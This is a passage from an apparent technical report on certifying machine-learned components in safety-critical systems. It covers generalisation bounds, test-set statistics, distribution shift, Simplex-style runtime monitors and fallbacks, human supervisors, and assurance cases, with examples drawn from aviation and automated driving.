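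Developers also weaken the guarantee each time they reuse a test set. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024) warn in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* that testing several models on the same set without careful control can invalidate the guarantee. If developers test 1,000 finished networks and keep the best, they can allow for lucky scores by dividing δ by 1,000, which raises the number of images needed from 3.8 million to about 7.3 million.

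### Bounds from the size of the model

Labelled images are expensive, so developers would prefer to get a bound from the training data and use every image for training. The error on those images is too optimistic, however, because training selected the weights to fit them. The correction for 1,000 networks can be extended to all the networks that training could have produced. With W weights stored as 32-bit numbers, there are at most 2^(32W) of them, and the margin becomes

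ε = √((22W + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

A network with seven million weights would need nearly eight billion training images for a margin of 0.1.

A more refined version replaces the count with the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, d. This is the largest number of inputs that networks of a given design could label in every possible way. EASA gives the bound as

gap < √((d·ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)) / n)

If d is one million, a training set of one million images allows a gap of 0.83. Even 100 million images allow a gap of 0.23.

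For large networks, such bounds are usually vacuous, meaning true but useless. *Model Merging is Secretly Certifiable* (2025) gives the example of a guarantee that the error is below 200%. The bounds are this loose because they must hold for every network of the same design, including one that has only memorised its training images. Real training rarely produces such a network, but the formula doesn't account for the reasons.

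### PAC-Bayes bounds

PAC-Bayes bounds ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct") take some account of what training did. Before seeing the data, the developer fixes a probability distribution P over the weights. After training, the developer chooses a second distribution, Q, usually centred on the trained weights. The standard bound, as given by Vashishtha (2026), in *Dimension-Free PAC-Bayes Generalization for Deep Neural Networks via Dirichlet Processes*, is

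E_out(Q) ≤ E_train(Q) + √((KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / 2n)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far training moved the distribution. The penalty depends on this divergence rather than on the number of possible networks. With 60,000 training images and δ = 0.001, a margin of 0.1 allows a divergence of about 1,190. For a network with a million weights, that is roughly 0.001 per weight, so most weights must remain almost as uncertain as they were before training.

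In 2017, Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy used this approach to bound the error of a small network that sorted handwritten digits into two groups. The bound was about 16%, and the measured error was about 3%. Two years later, Wenda Zhou and colleagues bounded the error of a compressed network on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, at 96.5%. That is barely better than random guessing, which is wrong 99.9% of the time.

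Than and Phan (2025) point out in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* that more recent bounds for large language models apply to compressed and fine-tuned versions of those models. A good bound for the altered model need not hold for the original. Many PAC-Bayes bounds also apply to a network that draws its weights at random from a distribution each time it runs, whereas certifiers want to assess a single network with fixed weights.

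Than and Phan report error bounds for 30 unaltered ImageNet networks with up to 600 million parameters. For one with a measured error of 0.2, they certify an error of at most 0.3. But the version of the bound they compute from training data depends on the network only through its training error. The rest of the formula describes how the training images are spread over regions of the input space. A program that memorised those images would have no training error and would get a certificate at least as good, although it would fail on nearly everything else. The theorem therefore cannot hold for every trained model, although Than and Phan state that it does.

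A held-out test does better and needs no theory of networks. An error of 0.2 on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images supports an upper limit on the error of about 0.207 at 99% confidence, provided nobody used those images to choose the network. EASA accepts this approach for now but notes that it requires a large test set in addition to the training set.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction attaches a region of possible answers to each output instead of bounding the network's error rate. Suppose engineers run the camera function on 999 fresh images that contain aircraft and measure how far each reported position is from the true one. They sort the distances and take the 950th, say 12 pixels. From then on, they draw a circle with a radius of 12 pixels around every reported position. If the next image comes from the same source as the 999, then

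P(the aircraft is inside the circle) ≥ 0.95

This holds however inaccurate the network is, because a less accurate network gets a bigger circle. To guarantee a failure rate of one in a million, engineers need at least 999,999 calibration images. With fewer, the guarantee holds only if the region covers the whole image.

The 95% is an average over all images and all the calibration sets the engineers might have drawn. Suppose 2% of images show snow. The circle could contain the aircraft in 96% of the other images and only 46% of the snowy ones, and the average would still be 95%. On a January flight over the snow-covered Alps, the circle would then contain the aircraft in 46% of images. Engineers can calibrate separately for snow, but only if they already suspect that it matters.

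### What EASA's research projects found

Much of EASA's thinking on generalisation comes from two projects with Daedalean, a Zurich start-up that develops autonomous flight software. The first, CoDANN, ran from July 2019 to March 2020 and used a camera system that guides landings. It concluded that generalisation bounds for large models were often too loose unless the amount of training data was unreasonably large.

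The project also produced the W-shaped process that EASA's guidance for learned components is based on. In the first half of the W, developers prepare the data, train the network and verify the trained model. In the second half, they implement the model on the aircraft's computer and verify it there. A separate check confirms that they used the data correctly throughout.

CoDANN II followed from July 2020 to May 2021 and studied visual traffic detection, which is also the camera function's task. Cima and colleagues examined how to preserve a performance guarantee when developers move a network to different hardware. They also wrote that any guarantee requires operating inputs to fit the distribution identified during development. A monitor can look for inputs that do not fit.

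A network can learn something its developers did not intend. Aviation Week's *Daedalean Advances First AI Applications With EASA Project* reports that, in this work, a network trained to detect aircraft mistook a traffic cone for a helicopter. Its training images included the Robinson R66, whose rotor pylon has a similar triangular shape. A test set of pictures taken in flight would probably contain no traffic cones, so even a perfect score on it would not have revealed the problem.

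EASA then commissioned a two-year project called MLEAP from Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software firm Numalis. In *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), the MLEAP Consortium calculated several published bounds on the generalisation gap for three aviation applications. The table gives the range of three of these bounds. For an error rate between 0 and 1, a bound of 1 or more is vacuous.

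| Application | Trainable parameters | Bounds before training | Bounds after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu collision avoidance | About 13,000 | 0.02 to 1.2 | 0.008 to 0.06 |
| Finding dents in aircraft skin | 7 million | 2,250 to 1.6 million | 15 to 468 |
| Transcribing air traffic control speech | 310 million | 1 million to 3 billion | 90 to 16,425 |

The bounds are useful only for ACAS Xu, which has a small network and a huge table of training data. Even there, they don't show that the advice is right. The consortium describes a case in which the scores of two advisories differ by 1%, so small errors in each could change which one the system issues. A bound on the average error in the scores is therefore a poor guide to how often the aircraft turns the wrong way.

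The consortium identified more than fifteen factors that affect whether a dataset is complete and representative. None of the methods it tried could isolate even a few of these factors, and all the methods needed expert interpretation. It explained that an objective estimate of representativeness requires knowing the full extent and distribution of whatever the data should represent. But developers collect data partly because they lack that knowledge.

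The results on robustness were more encouraging, though most formal proofs covered only the region around individual inputs. The consortium recommended combining proofs with statistical tests and trials in realistic conditions. For generalisation, it proposed a similar combination that included simulation, conformal prediction and an analysis of the remaining errors, and it put "guarantee" in quotation marks when describing the result.

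### When operating data differ from test data

All the guarantees above assume that test images and operating images come from the same distribution, and most also assume that the images are independent. Video frames are not independent, because misses tend to cluster in successive frames. At 30 frames a second, a camera collects 3.8 million images in 35 hours, which would be the number Hoeffding's inequality requires if the images were independent. If each encounter with another aircraft lasts 20 seconds, however, those images show only about 6,300 encounters. Counting each encounter as one independent sample increases the margin from 0.001 to about 0.024.

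Video can also make the error rate itself look too low. EASA wants the test and training sets to share no data points. Two frames a thirtieth of a second apart are different data points but almost the same picture, so if one is in each set, the test partly measures memorisation. Developers can avoid this by assigning whole flights to one set or the other. Even then, flights on the same day may share weather and scenery.

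Rare events are a different problem because they hardly affect an average. If one image in 100,000 shows an aircraft in front of a low sun, a network that misses all of them has an overall error rate only 0.00001 higher. This is a hundredth of the margin that 3.8 million test images provide.

Distribution shift changes the average itself. Suppose the camera function makes errors on 2% of ordinary images and 40% of snowy ones. With 1% snow in the test set, its measured error is about 2.4%. If 20% of the images in a northern winter show snow, the error rises to 9.6%, although the network has not changed. For a known change in frequencies, engineers can use the inequality

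new error ≤ old error + TV

TV, the total variation distance, is the largest change in the probability of any set of inputs. Here it is 0.19, so the limit is about 21%. The inequality is valid but loose, and engineers can use it only if they know how common snow will be. If the test set contained no snowy images, its results would give no information about the error on them.

Accuracy can drop sharply even when the change in inputs looks small. In 2019, Benjamin Recht and colleagues built a new test set for ImageNet by following the original procedure as closely as they could. The accuracy of existing classifiers fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. Sampling error on the original 50,000 images is less than one point at 99% confidence, so chance cannot explain the drop. The new images were slightly harder, in ways nobody had specified.

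Pang Wei Koh and colleagues collected further examples in 2021. In one, a network that looked for tumours in tissue slides was about 93% accurate on slides from the hospitals in its training data and 70% accurate on slides from a new hospital. In the MLEAP project, a speech model that Airbus trained only on recordings from French airports did worse on other accents. An airline that buys equipment developed in one country and flies it in another would create the same kind of shift.

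### What a predictive theory would have to deliver

Engineers need to know which inputs will make the network fail, how often those inputs occur and why the network fails on them. Let F be a set of inputs on which a theory predicts that failure is possible. The theory would have to support a statement of the form

P(the network fails on x, and x is not in F) ≤ δ

F must also be small, since a theory that put every input in F would always be right. If F contained aircraft in front of a low sun, engineers could exclude those conditions from the operational design domain or give the task to another sensor.

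Such a theory already exists for the tiny network whose faulty weight made it miss every aircraft darker than its background. Its failure rate is the proportion of aircraft that are darker than their background. If that proportion rises in winter, engineers can recalculate the failure rate without another test. Engineers who know why a network fails can therefore predict its failure rate on a new distribution, which they cannot do from a bound based on counting errors.

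For a large network, the explanation would also have to separate several causes of poor performance. Delseny and colleagues distinguish three: no network of the chosen design can do the task well enough, the training data led to the wrong network, or the training procedure stopped before reaching the best one available. More data would help in the second case but not necessarily in the others.

In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue that a theory of training is beginning to take shape. They call it "learning mechanics" because it would describe how weights change during training, much as physics describes how objects move under forces. Unlike scientists in many other fields, researchers who study training know the equations that drive the process and can record every weight at every step, so they can test predictions quickly.

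Their evidence includes simplified networks that researchers can solve exactly and laws that relate performance to model size. The most practical example concerns the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each step. In ordinary training, the best rate changes with the width of the network. A theory of very wide networks showed how to rescale the settings so that the best rate stays nearly constant. Developers can now find the best rate on a small model and use it on a large one.

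Simon and colleagues also address the objection that decades of work have produced no such theory. They reply that modern networks provide many new regularities to study and that major sciences usually took decades to develop. Other sceptics say that theorists understand only systems far simpler than a large language model. Simon and colleagues agree that a full account of such models will take considerable time, but they cite the learning-rate result as proof that partial theories are already useful. Another objection is that AI will work out the theory before people do. They reply that people will need a theory they can follow to oversee AI. For certification, it would not matter who found the theory, as long as an assessor could check its predictions.

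For certification, the most serious objection is that the field needs a theory of data more than a theory of networks. Simon and colleagues answer that it needs both, and list a theory of natural data among their open problems. Engineers could not work out from even a complete account of training how aircraft look against snow, or how often pilots will encounter them there.

Simon and colleagues also want learning mechanics to favour accurate average-case predictions over rigorous worst-case bounds, and to describe coarse statistics instead of individual outputs. This is a reasonable way to build a science, and developers could eventually use it to work out how many images they need for a given average error. But it would not solve the problem of rare events. Simon and colleagues want to define the limits of where the theory applies, and they expect it to fail in many small-scale or otherwise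 special cases, so an authority would need to know whether the camera function was one of them.

Researchers could test a candidate theory as Harper wanted, by trying to refute it. Given a trained camera network and its training data, they would use the theory to predict the network's miss rate in conditions absent from both the training and test sets, such as aircraft over fresh snow at dusk. They would publish the predictions before any test flights. If the theory survived many such trials, on networks and conditions chosen by people who hoped to see it fail, an assessor would have a reason to trust its predictions about untested conditions.

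## Limiting an intelligent component with a simpler monitor or a human supervisor

Engineers have no theory that predicts where a learned component will fail, but they can try to limit the harm when it does. They let the component run the system in ordinary conditions and have a simpler program take over before a bad output causes an accident. For example, if a neural network chose the aeroplane's altitude, the altitude limiter would keep the aeroplane below its ceiling however badly the network chose, and engineers could show this without examining the network's weights.

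### The Simplex architecture

Control engineers call this design the Simplex architecture. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, trace the name to 1998 and credit Lui Sha with bringing it to aerospace in 2001. It has four parts:

- A complex controller, such as a neural network, normally steers the vehicle.
- A fallback controller performs a simple manoeuvre, such as braking, that engineers can verify.
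- A monitor checks whether the vehicle is approaching a state from which the fallback could no longer recover.
- A switch then gives control to the fallback.

The monitor and the fallback can be simple because they deal only with safety and don't have to find a good route or arrive on time. The complex controller may still contain functions that nobody asked for, as Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) acknowledges, but they should not affect safety. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, add that engineers need not repeat the safety verification when they change the complex controller. That would greatly help with a network that its maker retrains every few weeks.

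### Setting the switching boundary

Take the braking car again, which needs 75 m to stop from 30 m/s at a deceleration of 6 m/s². If full braking is the fallback, a monitor that waited until the stopped lorry was 75 m away would act too late, because switching takes time and the complex controller might be accelerating meanwhile. Engineers can work out the extra distance from worst-case assumptions, for example:

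1. The monitor checks every 0.1 seconds, and the brakes need another 0.4 seconds to reach full force, so up to half a second passes before the car slows.
2. If the complex controller accelerates at 2 m/s² throughout that time, the car covers 15.25 m and reaches 31 m/s.
3. Braking from 31 m/s takes 31²/12, or about 80.1 m.
4. The measured distance may be wrong by up to 5 m.

The monitor must therefore switch when the lorry is about 100.3 m away. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) gives the general method, which is to start with the set of states from which the fallback can recover and shrink it according to how fast the state can change between checks. The margins reduce the maximum safe speed of a car that can detect obstacles 100 m ahead from 35 m/s to just below 30 m/s.

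On ice, where the car slows at only 2 m/s², the same calculation gives about 260 m. A boundary set for ice will make the car brake far too early in summer, but the fallback will fail in winter if engineers set the boundary for dry roads. The monitor therefore needs a trustworthy measurement of tyre grip.

For an aeroplane above mountains, no short formula describes the boundary, so a computer can instead simulate the fallback during the flight. Before passing on a command, it predicts the resulting state and simulates a recovery from there. If that recovery fails, the computer rejects the command and uses the recovery it found one step earlier. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) used such checks so that even the fallback did not need to be verified. In their case study, neural networks controlled groups of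 F-16s and occasionally issued unsafe commands, but the researchers proved that the aircraft would not collide. The proof depends on how well the computer's model predicts the aircraft's motion.

### ASTM F3269

The standards body ASTM International adapted this design for drones in 2017 and revised it in *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269, 2021). The standard separates the trigger threshold, where the monitor switches, from the predefined bounds, which the system must never cross. In the braking example, the threshold is 100.3 m from the lorry and the bound is the lorry itself.

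Designers must also work out the system's coverage:

coverage = conditions where a monitor works ∩ conditions where a fallback works

If the monitor works by day and night but the fallback can stop the car only on dry roads, the architecture covers only dry roads, and the designer must prevent use anywhere else. According to Nagarajan and colleagues, the monitor, switch and fallback need the same integrity level as the function they protect. The complex controller does not have to meet that requirement, but ASTM warns designers not to use the architecture to make up for a poor controller.

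### When the monitor and the controller fail together

Suppose the complex controller would breach its safety limit once in 10⁴ hours and the monitor misses one breach in 10⁵. The accident rate would then appear to be

10⁻⁴ per hour × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻⁹ per hour

This meets aviation's limit for a catastrophic failure condition, and testers could demonstrate the first figure in about 30,000 hours. But the second figure has to be the chance that the monitor misses a real breach. Engineers usually measure it with breaches they stage themselves, so the product is correct only if the monitor does equally well in the conditions that cause real breaches.

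Low sun might hide the lorry from both the controller and the monitor, especially if they share a camera. Let c be the share of breaches with a cause that also blinds the monitor:

accident rate = 10⁻⁴ × (c + (1 − c) × 10⁻⁵)

| Breaches that also blind the monitor | Accidents per hour |
|---|---|
| None | 10⁻⁹ |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 10⁻⁷ |
| 1 in 100 | About 10⁻⁶ |

Engineers can't rule out an overlap this small by watching the system in service. To show with 95% confidence that the monitor misses at most one real breach in 10⁵, the monitor would have to catch about 300,000 breaches in a row. At one breach per 10⁴ hours, this would take 3 billion hours, as long as testing the whole system directly would take.

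According to *GURU* (2026), the established defence against shared software faults in nuclear control systems is to design the copies differently. This reduces c, but there is no accepted way to show that c is below one in 100,000.

Rushby, in *Assurance For Increasingly Autonomous (IA) Safety Critical Systems*, a talk from 2018, describes another approach, which he developed with Littlewood. The assessor estimates the probability that the monitor contains any fault at all, instead of how often it misses a breach. A monitor either has a fault or doesn't, whatever the sun is doing, so the assessor can multiply:

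accident rate ≤ breach rate × P(monitor has a fault)

An assessor who is 99% confident that the monitor is faultless can claim a limit of 10⁻⁶ per hour. That confidence seems achievable for a short program with written requirements. A limit of 10⁻⁹ requires 99.999% confidence, which would be very hard to justify. The monitor's requirements and inputs must also be faultless, so a perfectly written program that gets its distances from a blinded camera would not qualify.

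The breach rate appears in both formulas, so an update to the complex controller can still make the system more dangerous. The advantage that Hobbs and colleagues describe holds in full only if the monitor and the fallback never fail.

### Evidence from aircraft and cars

The US Air Force has flown a system of this kind, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), on its F-16 fighters since 2014. The pilot is the complex controller. The computer keeps predicting the path of one fixed manoeuvre, a roll to wings level and a 5 g pull-up, and carries it out if the path comes too close to the ground on a stored terrain map. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g. His aircraft fell from 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds, and the system recovered it less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

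The designers ranked preventing collisions third among their requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. From the results, the designers decided that an intervention would not be a nuisance if less than 1.5 seconds remained before recovery became impossible. One pilot said that a single false activation would probably lead pilots to turn the system off.

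Simple arithmetic supports him. If real danger arises once in 10,000 hours and false alarms occur once in 100 hours, about 99% of interventions are unnecessary. Even that false-alarm rate is hard to achieve, because a monitor that checks ten times a second can raise only one false alarm in 3.6 million checks.

Hobbs and colleagues put the reliability of Auto GCAS at 98%. If this means it prevents 98 out of 100 crashes, it is an excellent safety device, but its miss rate is 2,000 times the one assumed in the calculation above. Automatic emergency braking has a similar role in cars. Jessica Cicchino of the IIHS found in 2017 that cars with emergency braking and a collision warning ran into the vehicle ahead about half as often as similar cars without them.

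Unnecessary interventions can also be fatal. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after software meant to stop the nose from rising too far repeatedly pushed it down in response to a false reading from a single sensor. The software was far simpler than a neural network, so simplicity alone does not make an override safe.

### Safety nets for collision avoidance

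Christensen and colleagues studied a different safeguard for simplified systems related to ACAS Xu. They trained each network on its whole table of advice, then checked its output against the table at every point. Wherever the network was wrong, they stored the correct answer in a "safety net". In flight, the computer finds the table point nearest to the current situation, looks it up in the safety net, and uses the network only if there is no entry.

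| | Turn advice | Climb and descent advice |
|---|---|---|
| Number of networks | 40 | 9 |
| Points checked per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Average agreement with the table | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of all networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of all stored corrections | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |

Both systems would fit in a current flight management computer with 512 MB of memory, whereas the full table needs at least 4 GiB. Each is correct by construction at every listed point. The assurance comes entirely from the table, because even the worst network could pass with enough corrections.

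The guarantee does not cover situations between the points. The software rounds these to the nearest point, whereas the original systems interpolated between several. The tables also cover much less than a real system must. At a similar spacing, the full ACAS Xu specification would need about 1.2 billion points, compared with the 53,792 that each turn network has now. For the camera function, nobody has a table of correct answers to check the outputs against.

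### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A monitor can also check what goes into a learned component. Fisher, Collins and colleagues, in *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems*, propose that an autonomous system compare its current condition with the limits of its certification while it runs. It could easily detect that a sensor is reporting 10 times a second instead of the expected 20, but incorrect data that arrive on time are harder to detect.

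For learned components, Rushby suggested building a compact description of the training inputs and raising an alarm when a new input does not fit. He said he had no evidence that this worked. In 2019 Eric Nalisnick and colleagues published tests of a similar idea, using networks that estimate how probable an image is. Networks trained on photographs of animals and vehicles assigned higher probabilities to pictures of house numbers than to the photographs.

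Other detectors use the classifier's own scores, on the assumption that it will be less confident about something new. Shiyu Liang and colleagues reported in 2018 that a basic detector of this kind missed 34.7% of unfamiliar images when set to reject 5% of familiar ones. Their improved version missed 4.3%. But in harder tests in the 2023 version of OpenOOD, a public benchmark, where the unfamiliar images resembled the training categories, common detectors missed more than half of them.

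Even a miss rate of 4.3% is 4,300 times the rate of one in 10⁵. At ten images a second, rejecting 5% of familiar images would also cause a false alarm every two seconds on average. Engineers could make the system wait for several alarms in a row before responding, but this delays the response, and successive images tend to share whatever misled the detector. A network may also be right about an unfamiliar image and wrong about a familiar one. For example, it may recognise an aircraft in an unusual colour but miss one against snow, even though its training images contained plenty of snow.

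### Wrong perceptions and missing fallbacks

If the braking monitor gets its distances from a learned vision system, it has the same errors as the controller. A simple program can check that perceptions change plausibly over time. Rushby gives the example of a system that reports a stop sign in three successive images, then a birdcage, then a stop sign again. This check would not reveal an aircraft that the camera function misses in every image, because a steady report of empty sky is plausible.

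A second kind of sensor, such as a radio receiver that picks up the positions other aircraft broadcast, can help check the camera function's reports. But the receiver can't help with aircraft that broadcast nothing, which are the ones the camera is most useful for detecting.

Some vehicles also have no safe state to fall back to. A car can stop, but an aeroplane can circle only if it has fuel and working controls. In 2009, when ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France flight 447, the autopilot disconnected and the crew had to take over. Rushby says there was no truly safe way to fly at that point, and that the advice to pilots is to hold pitch and thrust steady. He thinks software could do this at least as well as pilots, but notes that such a "never give up" mode lies outside standard certification concepts. It could be used to excuse weak design, or it could switch on when nothing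 is wrong.

Even pulling over and stopping to reduce risk can be dangerous. In October 2023 a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco hit a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path. It stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet, because the software had misclassified the collision and did not detect that she was under the car.

If a monitor often intervenes, it also removes the reason for having a complex controller. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) write in *Neural Simplex Architecture* that the fallback in the traditional Simplex design keeps control permanently after the first switch. Their version can return control to the neural network and retrain it after it issues an unsafe command. This recovers some of the performance, but a network that changes in service is much harder to certify than a frozen one.

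### The human supervisor as a monitor

Alves, Bhatt and colleagues (2018), in *Considerations in Assuring Safety of Increasingly Autonomous Systems*, point out that aviation currently relies on handing control from automation to a person. The supervisor then serves as both monitor and fallback, and engineers can assess a person, as they would a program, by how long the switch takes and how many breaches the monitor misses.

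In a 2017 driving simulator study, Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton measured how long 26 people took to take over from an automated car on a motorway when there was no emergency. People with nothing else to do took between about 2 and 26 seconds, with a median of 4.6. When they were reading, the median was 6.1. At 30 m/s, a car covers 138 m in 4.6 seconds and needs another 75 m to stop. The total of 213 m is more than twice the 100 m at which the car can detect the lorry. People react faster in emergencies, often in two or three seconds, but that still adds 60 to 90 m to the stopping distance. In another simulator study, Natasha Merat and colleagues found in 2014 that drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again after taking over.

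In 2018, Trent Victor and colleagues tested over-trust on a track where 76 people supervised a highly reliable automated car. After about half an hour, it failed to avoid a stationary car or a large bag in its lane. The researchers had explained the system's limits, and reminders kept the drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel. Even so, 21 drivers (28%) crashed while looking at the obstacle. Many had expected the car to deal with it.

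Such trust is hard to prevent when the automation is good. A supervisor who works 2,000 hours a year with a controller that breaches its limit once in 10⁴ hours will see an average of one breach every five years, which leaves almost no chance to practise intervening. The person's failures are also not independent of the machine's, since low sun that blinds a camera also dazzles the driver.

In March 2018 an Uber test car with a human supervisor killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Arizona. Rushby lists this among the crashes that runtime monitors would surely have prevented, and the car did have room to stop. US investigators found that it had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, and at about 19 m/s it needed about 30 m to stop. But Uber's engineers, worried about false alarms, had programmed the software to wait a second before braking hard, and they had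 disabled the manufacturer's emergency braking during automated driving. They relied on the supervisor to step in, but she was looking at her phone until about a second before the crash.

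## Arguing for safety with an assurance case

Uber's design depended on the assumption that the supervisor would be watching the road. In an assurance case, developers must write down such assumptions so that an assessor can challenge them. They state a claim about the system, break it into sub-claims, and support each sub-claim with evidence or a declared assumption. When the claim is about safety, engineers usually call the document a safety case.

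By contrast, DO-178C lists 71 objectives for level A software and 26 for level D (Rushby, 2017). Alves and colleagues point out that it does not explain why meeting these objectives makes software safe, although the committee that wrote it presumably debated the question. They add that current practice has produced safe aircraft, but that nobody really understands which parts of it made them safe. This makes it hard to decide what should replace structural coverage for a neural network. An assurance case lets the developer propose a replacement and argue for it.

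*An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016) traces the approach to a British committee on workplace safety in the 1970s. The committee found that detailed rules encouraged companies to comply without thinking and were often out of date by the time they took effect.

### A short case for the camera function

Suppose developers claim that the camera function is safe enough to use on one type of aeroplane within its ODD. A very short case might look like this:

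| Sub-claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Missing one aircraft in 1,000 is an acceptable risk | Hazard assessment, which assumes that the pilots also keep a lookout |
| In encounters like those tested, the function misses at most one aircraft in 1,000 | 3,000 recorded encounters with no misses (95% confidence) |
| Encounters in service will be like those tested | Comparison of the test flights with the ODD, weather records and traffic data |
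| The aeroplane runs the network that the engineers tested | Version records and tests on the aeroplane's computer |

If all four sub-claims are true, the main claim follows. The weakest is the sub-claim that encounters in service will be like those tested, because it relies on evidence about data to support a claim about the world. The developers can compare only the conditions they recorded, so they may overlook a difference in one they did not record, such as snow cover. The assurance case does not close this gap, but it shows an assessor where the gap is, which test reports alone might not.

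### Patterns and checklists

Researchers at the University of York have developed a template for this kind of argument (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021). *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* divides the work into six stages: scope, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. At the end of each stage, developers fill in a ready-made argument pattern with their own evidence.

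AMLAS is most detailed about data. Developers must set requirements for the data's relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance. A separate team must gather verification data that might make the model fail, and keep that data hidden from the developers. In one example, a system recognises 43 kinds of road sign at seven times of day, in seven kinds of weather and with eight degrees of obstruction, which gives 16,856 combinations. If the data contain no half-hidden 40 mph sign in light rain early in the morning, the developers must explain why this does not matter. They must also consider how their samples differ from the real world and justify any simulation they use. AMLAS specifies where an explanation is necessary but includes no test for whether it is right.

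*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies the process to a learned component that detects pedestrians for an emergency brake. The process produces 34 pieces of safety evidence. The brake operated in a simulator that also supplied the training images, so moving from training data to operation was much easier than it would be on a road.

AMLAS covers only the learned component and assumes that the safety requirements it receives from the wider system are correct. York's 2022 sequel, SACE (Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments), covers the whole system in its surroundings. Developers using SACE have to argue that they have identified the hazardous scenarios and that the system remains safe when it leaves its intended operating conditions.

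UL 4600, a standard first published in 2020 mainly for driverless vehicles, requires a safety case and lists many topics that the case must address. Developers can omit some topics if they explain why. They must also have the case independently assessed and collect data in service to check whether its claims still hold. The standard sets no maximum accident rate and prescribes no particular way to test a network.

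*Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems*, published by the Safety Critical Systems Club (2022), a British professional network, groups its objectives into three levels: the computation, the architecture around it and the complete platform. One architecture objective reads, "Operational inputs inconsistent with training inputs are tolerated." This is a sensible goal, but detectors still miss many unfamiliar inputs. The club acknowledges that its objectives have a stronger basis in theory than in practice and are not yet "proven through use".

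### Three properties in place of 71 objectives

The FAA's Overarching Properties go furthest in replacing a fixed list. An applicant would have to establish only three things:

- **Intent:** the behaviour that engineers have defined is correct and complete with respect to the behaviour people want.
- **Correctness:** the implementation behaves as defined under foreseeable operating conditions.
- **Innocuity** (formerly acceptability): parts that the defined behaviour does not require have no unacceptable effect.

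Engineers can establish intent, correctness and innocuity for the altitude limiter. For the camera function, intent requires defining "an image that contains an aircraft", correctness requires predicting how the network will behave on untested images, and innocuity requires knowing what else the network has learned. The three properties describe what certification needs more clearly than the 71 objectives do, but developers still have no established way to demonstrate any of them for the camera function.

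Alves and colleagues, writing for ARIAS, a NASA project on assurance for increasingly autonomous aircraft, propose choosing a property weak enough to assure but strong enough to matter for safety. Engineers would write a model of safe flight, divided by phase, and a monitor would check the whole flight against it. For example, if the automation prompts the pilot to lower the landing gear, it should soon detect that the gear is down and locked. If it doesn't, it might repeat the prompt, lower the gear itself or abandon the landing. The assurance case then has to show that good flights rarely violate the model and that every unsafe deviation violates it.

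This works well for landing gear, because a sensor can report the gear's position. For a car's vision system, Alves and colleagues suggest using a map to predict fixed features, such as a petrol station on the left, and checking that the system reports them. They recognise that this shows only that the system is interpreting its surroundings with some accuracy; it could still miss a pedestrian.

### Whether an argument can replace a method

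Suppose the limiter's developer offers, instead of structural coverage, a formal proof that the code gives the right output for all 2⁶⁴ pairs of altitudes. An assessor can accept this substitution because engineers agree on what such a proof shows and what it leaves out. But the camera function's developer has no equally well-understood method for showing that encounters in service will be like those tested, so an assessor who accepted an argument for that claim would be trusting the developer's judgement.

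Alves and colleagues acknowledge that assurance depends on predictable behaviour. To get it, aircraft designers may give up a single control law that adapts to speed and altitude and instead use as many as 30, each certified separately.

Alves and colleagues accept that no assurance case can be watertight for autonomous systems in unpredictable environments. They would still require one, because they see no credible basis for confidence other than evidence and argument. They would allow a catch-all sub-claim for unknown problems, but it would have no evidence behind it and would leave the case with an "ugly and visible incompleteness". This is more honest than hiding the gap, but an authority would still have to decide how much incompleteness to accept.

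### Searching for defeaters

Bloomfield and Rushby proposed a stricter kind of assurance case in *Assurance 2.0* (2020), after seeing ordinary cases "floundering" when applied to autonomous systems based on machine learning. The main claim must follow logically from the sub-claims, whereas many assurance cases need only make their conclusion likely. Assessors must also look for defeaters, which are reasons why a claim or a step in the argument might be wrong. They may construct a countercase, which argues for the opposite conclusion.

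For the camera function, an assessor might object that all the test flights took place between May and September, so none encountered fresh snow. The developers would have to resolve the objection or show that the remaining risk is negligible.

The aim is an indefeasible case, meaning that no credible new information would change the assessors' conclusion. This standard is demanding, but assessors can answer only the objections that somebody raises. Developers who search for triggering conditions under ISO 21448 have the same difficulty. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) adds that Assurance 2.0 sets no threshold for how strong evidence must be and leaves this to its users.

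### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006 an RAF Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Leaking fuel had probably reached a hot pipe in a compartment that had no fire suppression system. The aircraft's manufacturers had finished its safety case the year before.

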